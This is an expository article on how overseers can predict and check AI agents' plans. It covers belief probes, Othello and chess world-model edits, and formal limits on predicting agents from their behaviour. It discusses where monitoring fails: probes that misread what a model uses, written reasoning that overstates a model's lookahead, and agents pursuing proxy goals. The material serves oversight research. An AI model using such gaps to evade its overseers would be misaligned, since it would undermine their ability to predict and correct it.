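# From reading an agent's beliefs to predicting and checking its plans

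## What a decoded belief says about an agent's next move, and what it leaves open

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as a program that plays chess, a robot that carries parcels, or a language model that operates a computer. Many agents now run on neural networks, which acquire their behaviour from training, so nobody has written down the rules by which they choose. But researchers can often use a network's internal state in the middle of a task to estimate where the pieces stand on a board, or the agent's position on its internal map. Such an estimate is a decoded belief, a reading of what the agent represents about the world state, meaning the facts of the situation at that moment. "Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about experience.

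An overseer is a person or system that tries to predict, check or stop what an agent does. Decoding the agent's beliefs, or what it takes to be true, may help the overseer predict its actions and judge whether its plan is acceptable. The question is how much, since the agent's actions also depend on its goal, how it searches for a plan, and facts it does not represent.

### How a probe reads a belief

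A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are the network's activations. In the language model Llama-2-7B there are 4,096 of them for every word fragment at every layer. No single number carries the label "the door is locked", so researchers train a second, far smaller model to find the pattern that goes with a locked door. This small classifier is a probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, give its simplest form:

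$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a constant offset, and *g* is a function that turns the result into probabilities for the possible answers. The output *ŷ* is the probe's answer. To build a probe for the locked door, researchers record the activations in many situations, label each with the correct answer, and adjust *W* and *b* until the probe's answers match the labels, without changing the network itself. They then test the probe on situations not used in training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a more flexible, nonlinear probe to recover a coarse map from a language model as it moved through a grid of walls and open cells. The map included the rough positions of the agent and its target.

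A high test score may reflect the probe more than the network, because a flexible probe can memorise its examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised. They retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels and subtract the new accuracy from the original, calling the difference selectivity. If a probe scores 95% on the true labels and 90% on shuffled ones (invented figures), its selectivity is only 5 points, and its high score mostly reflects memorisation. Linear probes, like the one in the formula, tend to have high selectivity, and nonlinear ones low selectivity. Belinkov also reports that probes recover a fair amount from networks with randomised weights, so a raw accuracy means little without a baseline.

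### Available information and used information

If a probe passes all of these controls, the information is available in the activations, but the agent may not use it. Belinkov traces this problem to the order of training. The network first learns its own task, and the probe later learns a different one without reference to the network's output. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and no later layer may use it.

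Probes can recover information that a network doesn't need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained language networks on a main dataset and on control datasets in which a given property of the sentences, such as the tense of the main verb, could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both sets of networks.

To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations (or to the text the model works from), made to see whether the action changes with it. One method erases the information. If *w* is the direction in activation space along which the probe reads its answer, the edit removes whatever part of *h* lies along it:

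$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w \rVert^{2}}\,w$$

In another method, the experimenter takes the "locked" component from a run in which the door was locked, inserts it into a run in which the door is open, and checks whether the robot now turns away. Barez and colleagues warn that if erasing the information changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. They also warn that if an edit does change the action, it may have worked through a pathway that has little to do with the belief.

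*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that a probe can read a network's beliefs accurately along directions that barely affect the network's predictions. The paper studies a small network that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states. Ideal prediction requires keeping a running set of probabilities over those states, which the researchers could compute exactly. A probe fitted by ordinary least squares recovered these probabilities almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001. The researchers then shifted the activations along the probe's directions to simulate a change in belief, and compared the network's next prediction with the one the new belief implies. The prediction barely moved, and the error was 0.21. A second probe, fitted with a penalty on large weights, had about forty times the reading error of the first, but the same kind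 of edit using this probe gave a prediction error of only 0.002.

The reason lies in how the fitting works. Along each independent direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^{2} + \lambda/n}$$

where cov measures how far activity in that direction rises and falls with the target, *σ²* is how much the activity varies at all, *n* is the number of examples and *λ* the size of the penalty. With no penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a slight correlation, whether or not the network uses it. The network in this experiment did use its belief, since edits along the second probe's directions moved the output as they should. The first probe had read that belief from activations with almost no effect on the output.

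In a larger language model the split is less extreme. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They broke its activations down into thousands of simpler features and deleted these in groups. Deleting features that mattered both to a truth probe and to the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Averaged over five repetitions, the first two figures were 10.5% and 5.9%, so the difference remains but is moderate.

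### From a belief to an action

Even a belief shown to affect an agent's action does not determine it. One robot that finds a door locked may look for the key, while another goes home. According to *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of artint.info's online textbook, an agent's decision depends on the actions available to it, what it believes and observes, and its preferences. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a mechanism that turns beliefs and preferences into a choice. For prediction, it also helps to consider separately what the agent represents about the effects of its own actions.

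The belief about the world state is one of them. The transition model is what the agent represents about how each action would change that state, for instance that a push opens this door. The goal is whatever ranks outcomes for the agent, whether a reward, a learned value function or an instruction. The search procedure is the computation that turns beliefs and goals into a choice, including its depth, its shortcuts and its biases. An agent that combined the first three without error would choose the action of highest expected value under its belief:

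$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} b(s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

In this formula, *a* is a possible action and *s* is a possible present state of the world. *b*(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to *s*, which a probe tries to read. *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability, according to the agent's transition model, that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. *V*(*s′*) is the value of arriving in *s′*, meaning the best total the agent can still get from there, minus any penalties along the way. The two sums average this value over the present and next states the agent considers possible, and "arg max" picks the action with the highest average, *a*\*.

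artint.info's *One-Off Decisions*, from the same textbook, works such a sum for a robot that may fall down the stairs if it takes a short cut. The robot puts the chance of a fall at 0.2. In protective pads a fall has a value of 35 and a safe arrival 95, so the short cut with pads is worth 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83. Without pads the values are 3 and 100, and the average is 80.6. Both ways of taking the long route come out below 80, so the robot puts on the pads and takes the short cut. Now lower the chance of a fall in the robot's transition model to 0.1 and leave everything else alone. The short cut is worth 89 with pads and 90.3 without, and the pads come off. An overseer with a perfect reading of the robot's position and surroundings, but no reading of that one probability, could not have said which.

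The formula has no separate symbol for the search procedure. The procedure enters through *V*, because few agents can follow every consequence to its end. artint.info's *Agent Design Space* calls the distance an agent looks ahead its planning horizon, and an agent that looks only one step ahead myopic. It also distinguishes perfect rationality from bounded rationality, in which an agent takes the best action it can find with limited time and memory. Real agents have bounded rationality, and they can choose a worse action than the formula prescribes for their own beliefs. Okcu and colleagues have measured this shortfall in a language model.

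### A robot at a junction

A delivery robot stands at a junction. A parcel worth 3 points is two steps to the left, and a parcel worth 10 is four steps to the right. The robot loses 1 point per step, and the trip ends when it picks up a parcel. A probe of the robot's map shows both parcels in the right places. Which way will the robot go?

The robot can go either way with the same decoded belief. If it searches to the end of both corridors, it goes right, because that route is worth 6 and the left is worth 1. If it searches only two steps ahead, it finds only negative rewards in the right-hand corridor and goes left. It also goes left with full search if its goal values the left parcel at 12.

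| Robot | Value of left | Value of right | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 3 − 2 = 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Goes right |
| Two-step search | 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 (no parcel within two steps) | Goes left |
| Full search, left parcel valued at 12 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Goes left |
| Full search, open stairwell missing from its map | 3 − 2 = 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Goes right and falls |

The belief is still worth having, because a decoded belief settles the next move when every goal and search procedure the agent might plausibly have would lead to the same action. That isn't the case at this junction, but it would have been if the probe had shown that the robot's map contained no parcel on the right. The overseer could then have predicted that all of these robots would turn left.

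The two robots turn left for different reasons, and we cannot tell which reason a robot has from seeing it turn once. If the right-hand parcel is moved to within two steps in a second trial, the short-sighted robot goes right (8 against 1), while the other still goes left (10 against 8). Some methods for inferring goals from behaviour allow for agents with limited planning. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate an agent's goal and its computing limit together, from data such as routes and chess moves. The method in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) treats the agent as a planner with limited search, and can infer a goal even from a run that doubles back or ends in irreversible failure. However, Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that goals cannot in general be recovered from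 behaviour when the agent's picture of the world differs from the real one.

Limited search is common in language models too. The baseline lookahead agent in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) has the robot's two-step horizon by default, so its early decisions rest on estimates that look only two steps ahead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row with the whole board in the prompt, and turned 9,696 of their written reasoning traces into trees of the moves they had considered. The researchers then tried to predict each move with two calculations, one using the full tree and the other scoring only the position right after the model's own next move. The short-sighted calculation predicted better for every model they fitted. It was the only one to predict the move correctly on 1,236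 turns, compared with 512 for the full-tree calculation. Both calculations scored positions with a simple count of patterns on the board, so they are rough approximations of whatever the models compute. But when the researchers cut paragraphs out of the reasoning, the choice again depended mostly on the shallow part. An overseer who relied on the written lookahead would often have concluded that these models chose their moves using a deeper search than they did.

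### Predicting a plan and checking a plan

The last row of the table concerns a different task. An open stairwell lies three steps to the right of the junction, and the robot's map does not show it. The stairwell is an unrepresented state, meaning a fact that matters to the outcome or to the overseer but is absent from the agent's internal representation. It changes none of the predictions. The robot with full search still computes 6 against 1 and goes right, while the other two still go left and avoid the stairwell by luck.

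A plan is a sequence of future actions, or of their intended effects, that the agent represents before acting. Plan prediction means saying in advance which actions the agent will take. It requires knowing the agent's goal, its search procedure and its actual beliefs, including any mistaken ones. An overseer who used the true floor plan instead of the robot's mistaken beliefs about it would wrongly expect the robot to avoid the stairwell.

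A plan check means judging whether a known plan would lead to an acceptable outcome. Once the overseer knows that the plan is "four steps right, pick up the parcel", the robot's reasons for it no longer matter. The overseer needs the plan, its true consequences, and a standard of acceptability. The robot's own map is the wrong one for working out those consequences, because on that map the plan works perfectly. The standard has to be supplied separately. If there were no stairwell but the right-hand corridor ran through a hospital ward that is closed at night, the robot would reach its parcel, but whether the trip was acceptable would depend on the hospital's rules.

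An overseer can predict a robot's next move or check its plan without doing the other. A good prediction that the robot will turn right doesn't establish whether it should, and a sound check of the plan to turn right is of little use if the robot goes left.

Decoded beliefs can help an overseer check a robot's plan if the overseer has an independent map to compare them with, since a mismatch along the planned route is a reason to stop the robot. This works only for facts that somebody has trained a probe to decode. Barez and colleagues also warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a network does not encode a property, because the network may hold it in a form the probe cannot read. A missing fact is not always a fault, either. The textbook's example is a thermostat that represents only whether the room is cold, comfortable or hot, and whether its heater is on. This is enough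 to choose the right setting, although the representation would not change if the room filled with smoke.

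## Othello and chess sequence models: a known board and an open choice of move

The robot at the junction is invented, but some real networks have a readable internal map, and some of the most closely studied ones play board games. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on written lists of such moves ("F4, D3, ..."). They trained it only to predict the next move in the list, without showing it a board or giving it the rules.

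One version of the Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 tournament games between people. In games they had not seen, the random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, and the tournament version's was illegal 5.17% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers retrained the network without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

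### Finding the board and editing it

Li and colleagues then fitted a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network, so the probe's flexibility alone cannot explain the result.

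Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network represents a disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, so its representation of a black disc changes every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly, compared with 75% when the labels used black and white.

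Both groups also tested whether the network uses this board. Suppose Black opens with F4. White then has one disc, on D5, and can reply at D3, F3 or F5. An experimenter edits the activations so that the network's internal board shows the disc on E5 as white. On the altered board, F5 is illegal, D3 and F3 are still legal, and C3, E3 and G3 become legal. If the network uses its internal board, its predictions should change to match, even though the input moves are the same.

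Li and colleagues tried this on 1,000 positions, adjusting the activations until the probe's output matched the altered square. They counted an error for every illegal move among the network's top predictions and for every legal move missing from them. Judged by the legal moves on the altered board, the network averaged 2.68 errors per position before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

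Later studies have supported the result well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a four-layer network responds to such edits about as well as the original eight-layer one. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) retrained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and compared their internal representations without relying on probes. They consider their evidence for an internal board considerably stronger than that of earlier work. But when they asked the models for two moves in a row, the error rate rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%, even with the full set of random games. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found readable boards in networks trained on variants of the game with different rules. A probe fitted to one variant could edit the board of another nearly as well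 as that variant's own probe.

From about the thirtieth move on, however, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler calculation may be enough to find them. Edits to the board still worked in these positions (0.11 errors against 1.99), which suggests that the network has more than one way to find legal moves.

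### A set of legal moves and no favourite

The version trained on random games has nothing to win. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), it learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. If *V*(*s*) is the set of legal moves after the list of moves *s*, and |*V*(*s*)| is how many there are, the ideal prediction for a move *x* is

$$P(x \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{|V(s)|} & \text{if } x \text{ is in } V(s) \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

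After Black's F4 there are three legal replies, so each has probability 1/3. An overseer who reads the board perfectly can rule out 57 of the 60 moves in the network's vocabulary. But no method can correctly predict the next move of a random game more than one time in three here, or more than one time in four before the first move, when there are four possible openings. The networks come close to the formula above. Chawla and colleagues measured 0.995 for ordinary Othello, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to guessing among all moves and 1 is the formula.

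If the network always played its top-scoring move, its reply to F4 would be the same every time. That choice would depend on tiny deviations from 1/3 in the moves' probabilities, which can't be explained by the board position. The overseer could find out the move by running the network, but not by reading the board. In the formula for *a*\* given earlier, the random-game network assigns every legal move the same value, so even a perfect belief about the world state doesn't help rank them.

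The network trained on tournament games gives some legal moves much higher probability than others. To find out why, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In the tournament network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about how experts choose moves. The two networks could therefore represent the same position but propose different moves, so an overseer would need to know how each one uses the position to choose a move.

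Even the set of legal moves can depend on the rules in force as well as the moves already played. In one of Chawla and colleagues' Othello variants, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Many lists of moves are legal under both these rules and the ordinary ones but lead to different boards. A network trained on both games has a signal in its middle layers that indicates which game it is predicting. When the researchers changed that signal, the network applied the other game's rules to the same moves. The signal is part of what the previous section called the transition model, and an overseer who assumed ordinary Othello would work out the wrong consequences from a correct list of moves.

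### The chess network's estimate of skill

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the experiment to chess games played by people. The network learned to predict the next character in the records of 16 million online games, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. A linear probe on the network identified which of 13 possible contents a square had with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a network with random weights.

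To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and deleted it from the internal board, leaving the written record unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves would have been legal on a board lacking the piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The edit also blurred the network's representation of nearby pawns.

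Chess players differ in skill, so a network that predicts their moves benefits from estimating it. Karvonen trained a second probe to distinguish players with Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, below 1550 from those with ratings above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on a random network. Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. This gave a "skill vector", which Karvonen added to the network's activations or subtracted from them. The table gives the resulting win rates against the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess engine, over 5,000 games each.

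| Starting position | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row helps explain what the variable does. After 20 random moves, the network plays far worse, and the skill probe classifies 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. The network seems to continue a weak game with weak moves because that is what usually follows in its training data. Adding the skill vector restores much of its strength, so the network already had some of that ability.

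Suppose two games reach the same position, one through sensible play and the other through blunders. A board probe gives the same reading for both, but if the network's skill estimates differ, it will tend to continue well in one game and badly in the other. This is a fairly safe inference, though Karvonen measured win rates and not individual moves in matched positions. The edits were weak enough that over 98% of moves remained legal, which suggests that they left the network's representation of the board largely intact and changed how it chose among legal moves.

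Reading the skill estimate along with the board would improve an overseer's predictions but wouldn't single out a move, since strong players often disagree about the best one. Networks trained to win, such as Leela's, have a more definite ranking of moves.

### Internal readings against behavioural tests

Researchers disagree about whether findings like these show that a network has a world model, and about what would count as evidence, partly because they use the term differently. Chawla and colleagues use it for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, here the board. In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts the effects of actions, which a representation of the board does not do by itself.

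Legal moves are weak evidence that a network tracks the board, so Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose stricter behavioural tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without using the board, would make a legal move over 99% of the time. One test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two different openings that lead to the same board. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, and the version trained on tournament games scored 0.00. When they replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, the random-game version still finished 97% of its games without an illegal move, but the tournament version did so in only 5%. Nonlinear probes had read the board from the tournament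 version with about 90% accuracy, so the probe results gave little warning of these failures.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on how fully networks trained on random games represent the board. The researchers retrained networks on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that organises its knowledge by board should give the same answer for any two move lists that lead to the same position. The transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT, scored 0.703 on this test, no better than one that had never seen Othello (0.708). When the researchers retrained networks to output the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but had the right set of legal moves. They concluded that such a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. They also object that a probe cannot show which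 of several readable descriptions of the state a network uses.

Board edits answer much of that objection, because they change the network's predictions as the decoded board implies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the Othello findings as striking evidence that the network maintains an internal board. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that a failed behavioural test shows that a world model is missing only if the test drew out everything the network can do. That seems right for the retraining experiment, which measures what a network carries over to a new task, whereas the edits measure what it uses in its original task. The failure after random moves is harder to dismiss, because the task was still to play legal Othello.

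Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, applied both kinds of test to 24 chess networks, some of which made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. They tested each network against an adversary that played only legal moves, choosing those after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Every network made errors, and most could be made to err in nearly every game. Some errors were not illegal moves. The adversary succeeded 97% of the time against the standard network trained on 10 million random games, but in just over half of those cases the network had wrongly marked the game as finished. The standard network trained on 16 million human games was among the most robust. It failed in just under 40% of games that began normally, but in 86% of those that began with 60 random moves.

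They also found that the decoded boards had little or no causal role in most of these networks, which seems to contradict Karvonen. But they probed only the last layer and did not edit the board. Karvonen's results by layer suggest that both findings can be true, because the board is still readable at the last layer but by then has little remaining effect on the network's moves. In a smaller eight-layer network, deleting a piece at the fifth layer alone made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board. The same edit at the last layer gave 42.5%, barely above the 41% with no edit.

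The most awkward finding for an overseer is that a network can play an illegal move even when the probe's reading of the board is good enough to show that the move is illegal. Balogh and Jelasity ran another attack that steered each game towards positions where the probe's reading was worst. Even so, in the networks with the most training data, at most 19% of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board.

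## A medical assistant and the limits of predicting an agent from its behaviour

A probe needs access to a network's activations, which overseers often lack. A hospital that licenses an AI system may see only what the system recommends and how the patients fare. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an overseer can infer from such a record about what an agent will do in a new situation. Their assumptions mostly favour the overseer, who knows the agent's goal and has an unlimited record of its behaviour. The agent also always takes the action it believes best serves that goal. Even under these assumptions, the record may not rule out any action in the new situation.

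### Two models of the same patients

In the main example, an AI assistant chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and aims to help as many patients as possible recover (*Y* = 1). Recovery also depends on blood pressure, *Z*, which is either 0 or 1. A hidden variable *U* sums up everything else about a patient. It has five equally likely values, which we can think of as five types of patient. Blood pressure is 1 for types 1 and 4 and 0 for the others.

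The paper represents the assistant's beliefs as a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each variable's value from the variables that influence it. Two such models, here called A and B, contain these equations for treatment 0:

$$\text{A:}\quad Y = Z\cdot[U=4] + (1-Z)\cdot[U=1,3\text{ or }4]$$

$$\text{B:}\quad Y = Z\cdot[U\neq 1] + (1-Z)\cdot[U=3\text{ or }4]$$

A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. The first half of each equation applies when blood pressure is 1, and the second half when it is 0. In training, the first half therefore matters only for types 1 and 4, and in both models type 4 recovers and type 1 does not. The second half matters only for types 2, 3 and 5, and in both models only type 3 recovers. The two models also agree about treatment 1, so no amount of training data can distinguish them.

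Now the hospital gives the assistant patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. The first half of each equation then applies to all five types. With treatment 0, only type 4 recovers under model A, a rate of 0.2, while everyone except type 1 recovers under model B, a rate of 0.8. The table shows both treatments, with treatment 0 first.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Recovers in training? (A and B) | Pressure set to 1, model A | Pressure set to 1, model B |
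|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

An assistant with model A will choose treatment 1, and an assistant with model B will choose treatment 0. The training record isn't enough for an overseer to predict treatment 1. That treatment cured every training patient with a blood pressure of 1, while treatment 0 cured only half of them, but those patients were all of type 1 or 4, and the drug produces the same blood pressure in patients of other types.

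### When the record rules out a decision

Both models satisfy a condition that Bellot and colleagues call grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision, the probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes match the real ones. This is plausible for an agent with a lot of practice there. An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the record rules out at least one decision, meaning that no model compatible with the record makes that decision the best choice. It is strongly predictable if the record rules out every decision but one. With only two treatments, weak and strong predictability are equivalent.

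Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability, which compares best and worst cases. Patients who had a blood pressure of 1 and recovered under treatment 1 make up 0.4 of the training population. The record doesn't show how the other 0.6 would do with their blood pressure set to 1. Anywhere from none to all of them might recover, so the assistant may expect any recovery rate from 0.4 to 1. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. To rule out treatment 0, the lowest value for treatment 1 would have to exceed the highest value for treatment 0, but 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The reverse comparison gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the overseer cannot rule out treatment 1 either.

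In general, an agent is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair of decisions *d* and *d*\*,

$$\frac{m_{d}\,q_{d}}{q_{d}+u_{d}} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}$$

Here *q<sub>d</sub>* is the share of training cases under decision *d* that had the value the outside change imposes (a blood pressure of 1) and match what the agent observes about the present case before deciding. The average result in those cases is *m<sub>d</sub>*, and *u<sub>d</sub>* is the share of training cases that did not have the imposed value. The left side is the lowest result the agent could expect from *d*, and the right side is the highest it could expect from *d*\*. If the left side is larger, the agent will not choose *d*\*. The medical assistant observes nothing before deciding, so both denominators equal 1 and the formula reduces to the comparison above.

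Whether the assistant can be predicted depends heavily on how common the new value was in training. Each range in the example is 0.6 wide because 60% of the training patients had a blood pressure of 0. Two ranges of that width between 0 and 1 must overlap, so no treatment results could have made this assistant predictable. If blood pressure had been 1 for 90% of the patients, each range would have been 0.1 wide, and a moderate difference between the treatments would have been enough to make the assistant predictable.

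These limits account for every model that fits the record, however contrived. Bellot and colleagues mention this as a possible limitation, since they do not weight the models by probability. An overseer who considers model B far-fetched may reasonably bet on treatment 1, but the bet depends on a judgement about the assistant's beliefs that the record doesn't support.

### Weaker assumptions and other changes

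The paper recalculates the example under less convenient conditions. The next table gives the smallest advantage the assistant could see in one treatment over the other. A positive number would rule out the other treatment.

| Condition | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded assistant, blood pressure set to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
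| It pursues its own idea of recovery, which is present in at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It moves to older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1 | −0.55 | −1 |

The third row concerns an agent that has learned a substitute for the intended goal. If the overseer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to the intended goal, both figures fall to −1 and the record becomes useless. If an agent only notices differences above some threshold, the overseer can't rule anything out unless the advantage exceeds that threshold.

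The kind of change matters too. In the last row, the assistant knows how common each blood pressure is among the older patients, but not why it differs from training. Theorem 3 covers an agent that knows only that something about blood pressure will change, in which case no record can rule out any decision. A record from several environments gives limits at least as tight as those from a single environment. Causal knowledge also helps, such as knowing that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once a third, observed variable is taken into account.

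### Harm and fairness as the agent sees them

Behaviour also reveals little about whether an agent considers its decisions harmful. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harmful if the patient would have been better off under a default decision. They prove that an agent's behaviour usually determines only a range for the harm it expects.

In the medical example, we cannot tell from the record whether switching from treatment 0, the default, to treatment 1 would harm anyone. Among the training patients with a blood pressure of 0, the recovery rate is one in three under each treatment. Switching harms nobody if the same patients would recover under both, but it harms a fifth of the whole population if different patients would recover under each. Models A and B both imply the second case, since type 3 recovers only under treatment 0. A third model could imply the first and still fit the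 record, because no patient receives both treatments. An overseer checking a plan has the same difficulty determining the real harm.

The limits are less informative for fairness. The paper defines a decision as fair to a person if the expected result would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. If 60% of a group recovers, the agent may believe that membership of the other group would have changed this rate by anything from −0.6 to +0.4. This range always has a width of 1 and includes 0, so behaviour can never show that an agent regards its decision as unfair, or as anywhere near fair. A narrower criterion, which covers only the direct effect of group membership with everything else held constant, does allow informative limits.

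### What a probe would have to read

The overseer already knows the medical assistant's goal and knows that it chooses optimally, so reading the right beliefs would be enough to predict its action. A probe for the patient's blood pressure would return 1 whichever model the assistant had. A probe for the patient's type would not distinguish the models either, since both give each type a probability of 0.2. In the formula for *a*\*, the two assistants have the same *b*(*s*) and differ only in *T*, the transition model. The Othello and chess probes read only the equivalent of *b*(*s*).

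The models differ, for example, on whether treatment 0 would cure a type 5 patient whose blood pressure had been set to 1. To find out which model the assistant uses, an overseer with access to the activations could try changing the represented blood pressure from 0 to 1 and observing which treatment the assistant then prefers. This edit would be like those made to Othello-GPT's board. But the network might treat the edited value as evidence about the patient and infer type 1 or 4, as it rightly would have in training. It would then expect recovery rates of 0.5 with treatment 0 and 1 with treatment 1, and choose treatment 1 under either model. The edit has to produce the belief that a drug set the blood pressure to 1, which is different from the belief that the patient happens to have that blood pressure.

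### Known beliefs and an unknown goal

Suppose the overseer can read all of the assistant's beliefs, including its causal model, but doesn't know its goal. The usual approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour in a known environment. A reward function scores each action in each state, and the agent aims for a high total score. Researchers have applied this approach to people, robots and, more recently, language agents.

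The inference requires an assumption about how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such an assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner, which includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy *π*, a rule for what to do in every state. The observer knows the policy and looks for a planner and reward function that produce it, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

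Any reward function at all can be part of such a pair, because some planner will turn it into the observed policy. One alternative is especially awkward. For every planner *p* there is an opposite planner −*p*, which does with a reward function what *p* would do with its negative. If *p* maximises, −*p* minimises. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

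This ambiguity remains even when we can decode the assistant's beliefs. The next table gives an example in which we know from a probe exactly what recovery rates the assistant expects from treatments 0 and 1.

| Assistant | Expects 0.2 and 0.8 | Expects 0.8 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a recovery as +1 and picks the highest expected score | Treatment 1 (0.8 against 0.2) | Treatment 0 (0.8 against 0.4) |
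| Scores a recovery as −1 and picks the lowest expected score | Treatment 1 (−0.8 against −0.2) | Treatment 0 (−0.8 against −0.4) |
| Gives treatment 1 whatever it expects | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |

The assistant in the second row has a goal that favours illness and a planner that always picks the worst action for that goal. It behaves just like the assistant in the first row in these two situations and in all others.

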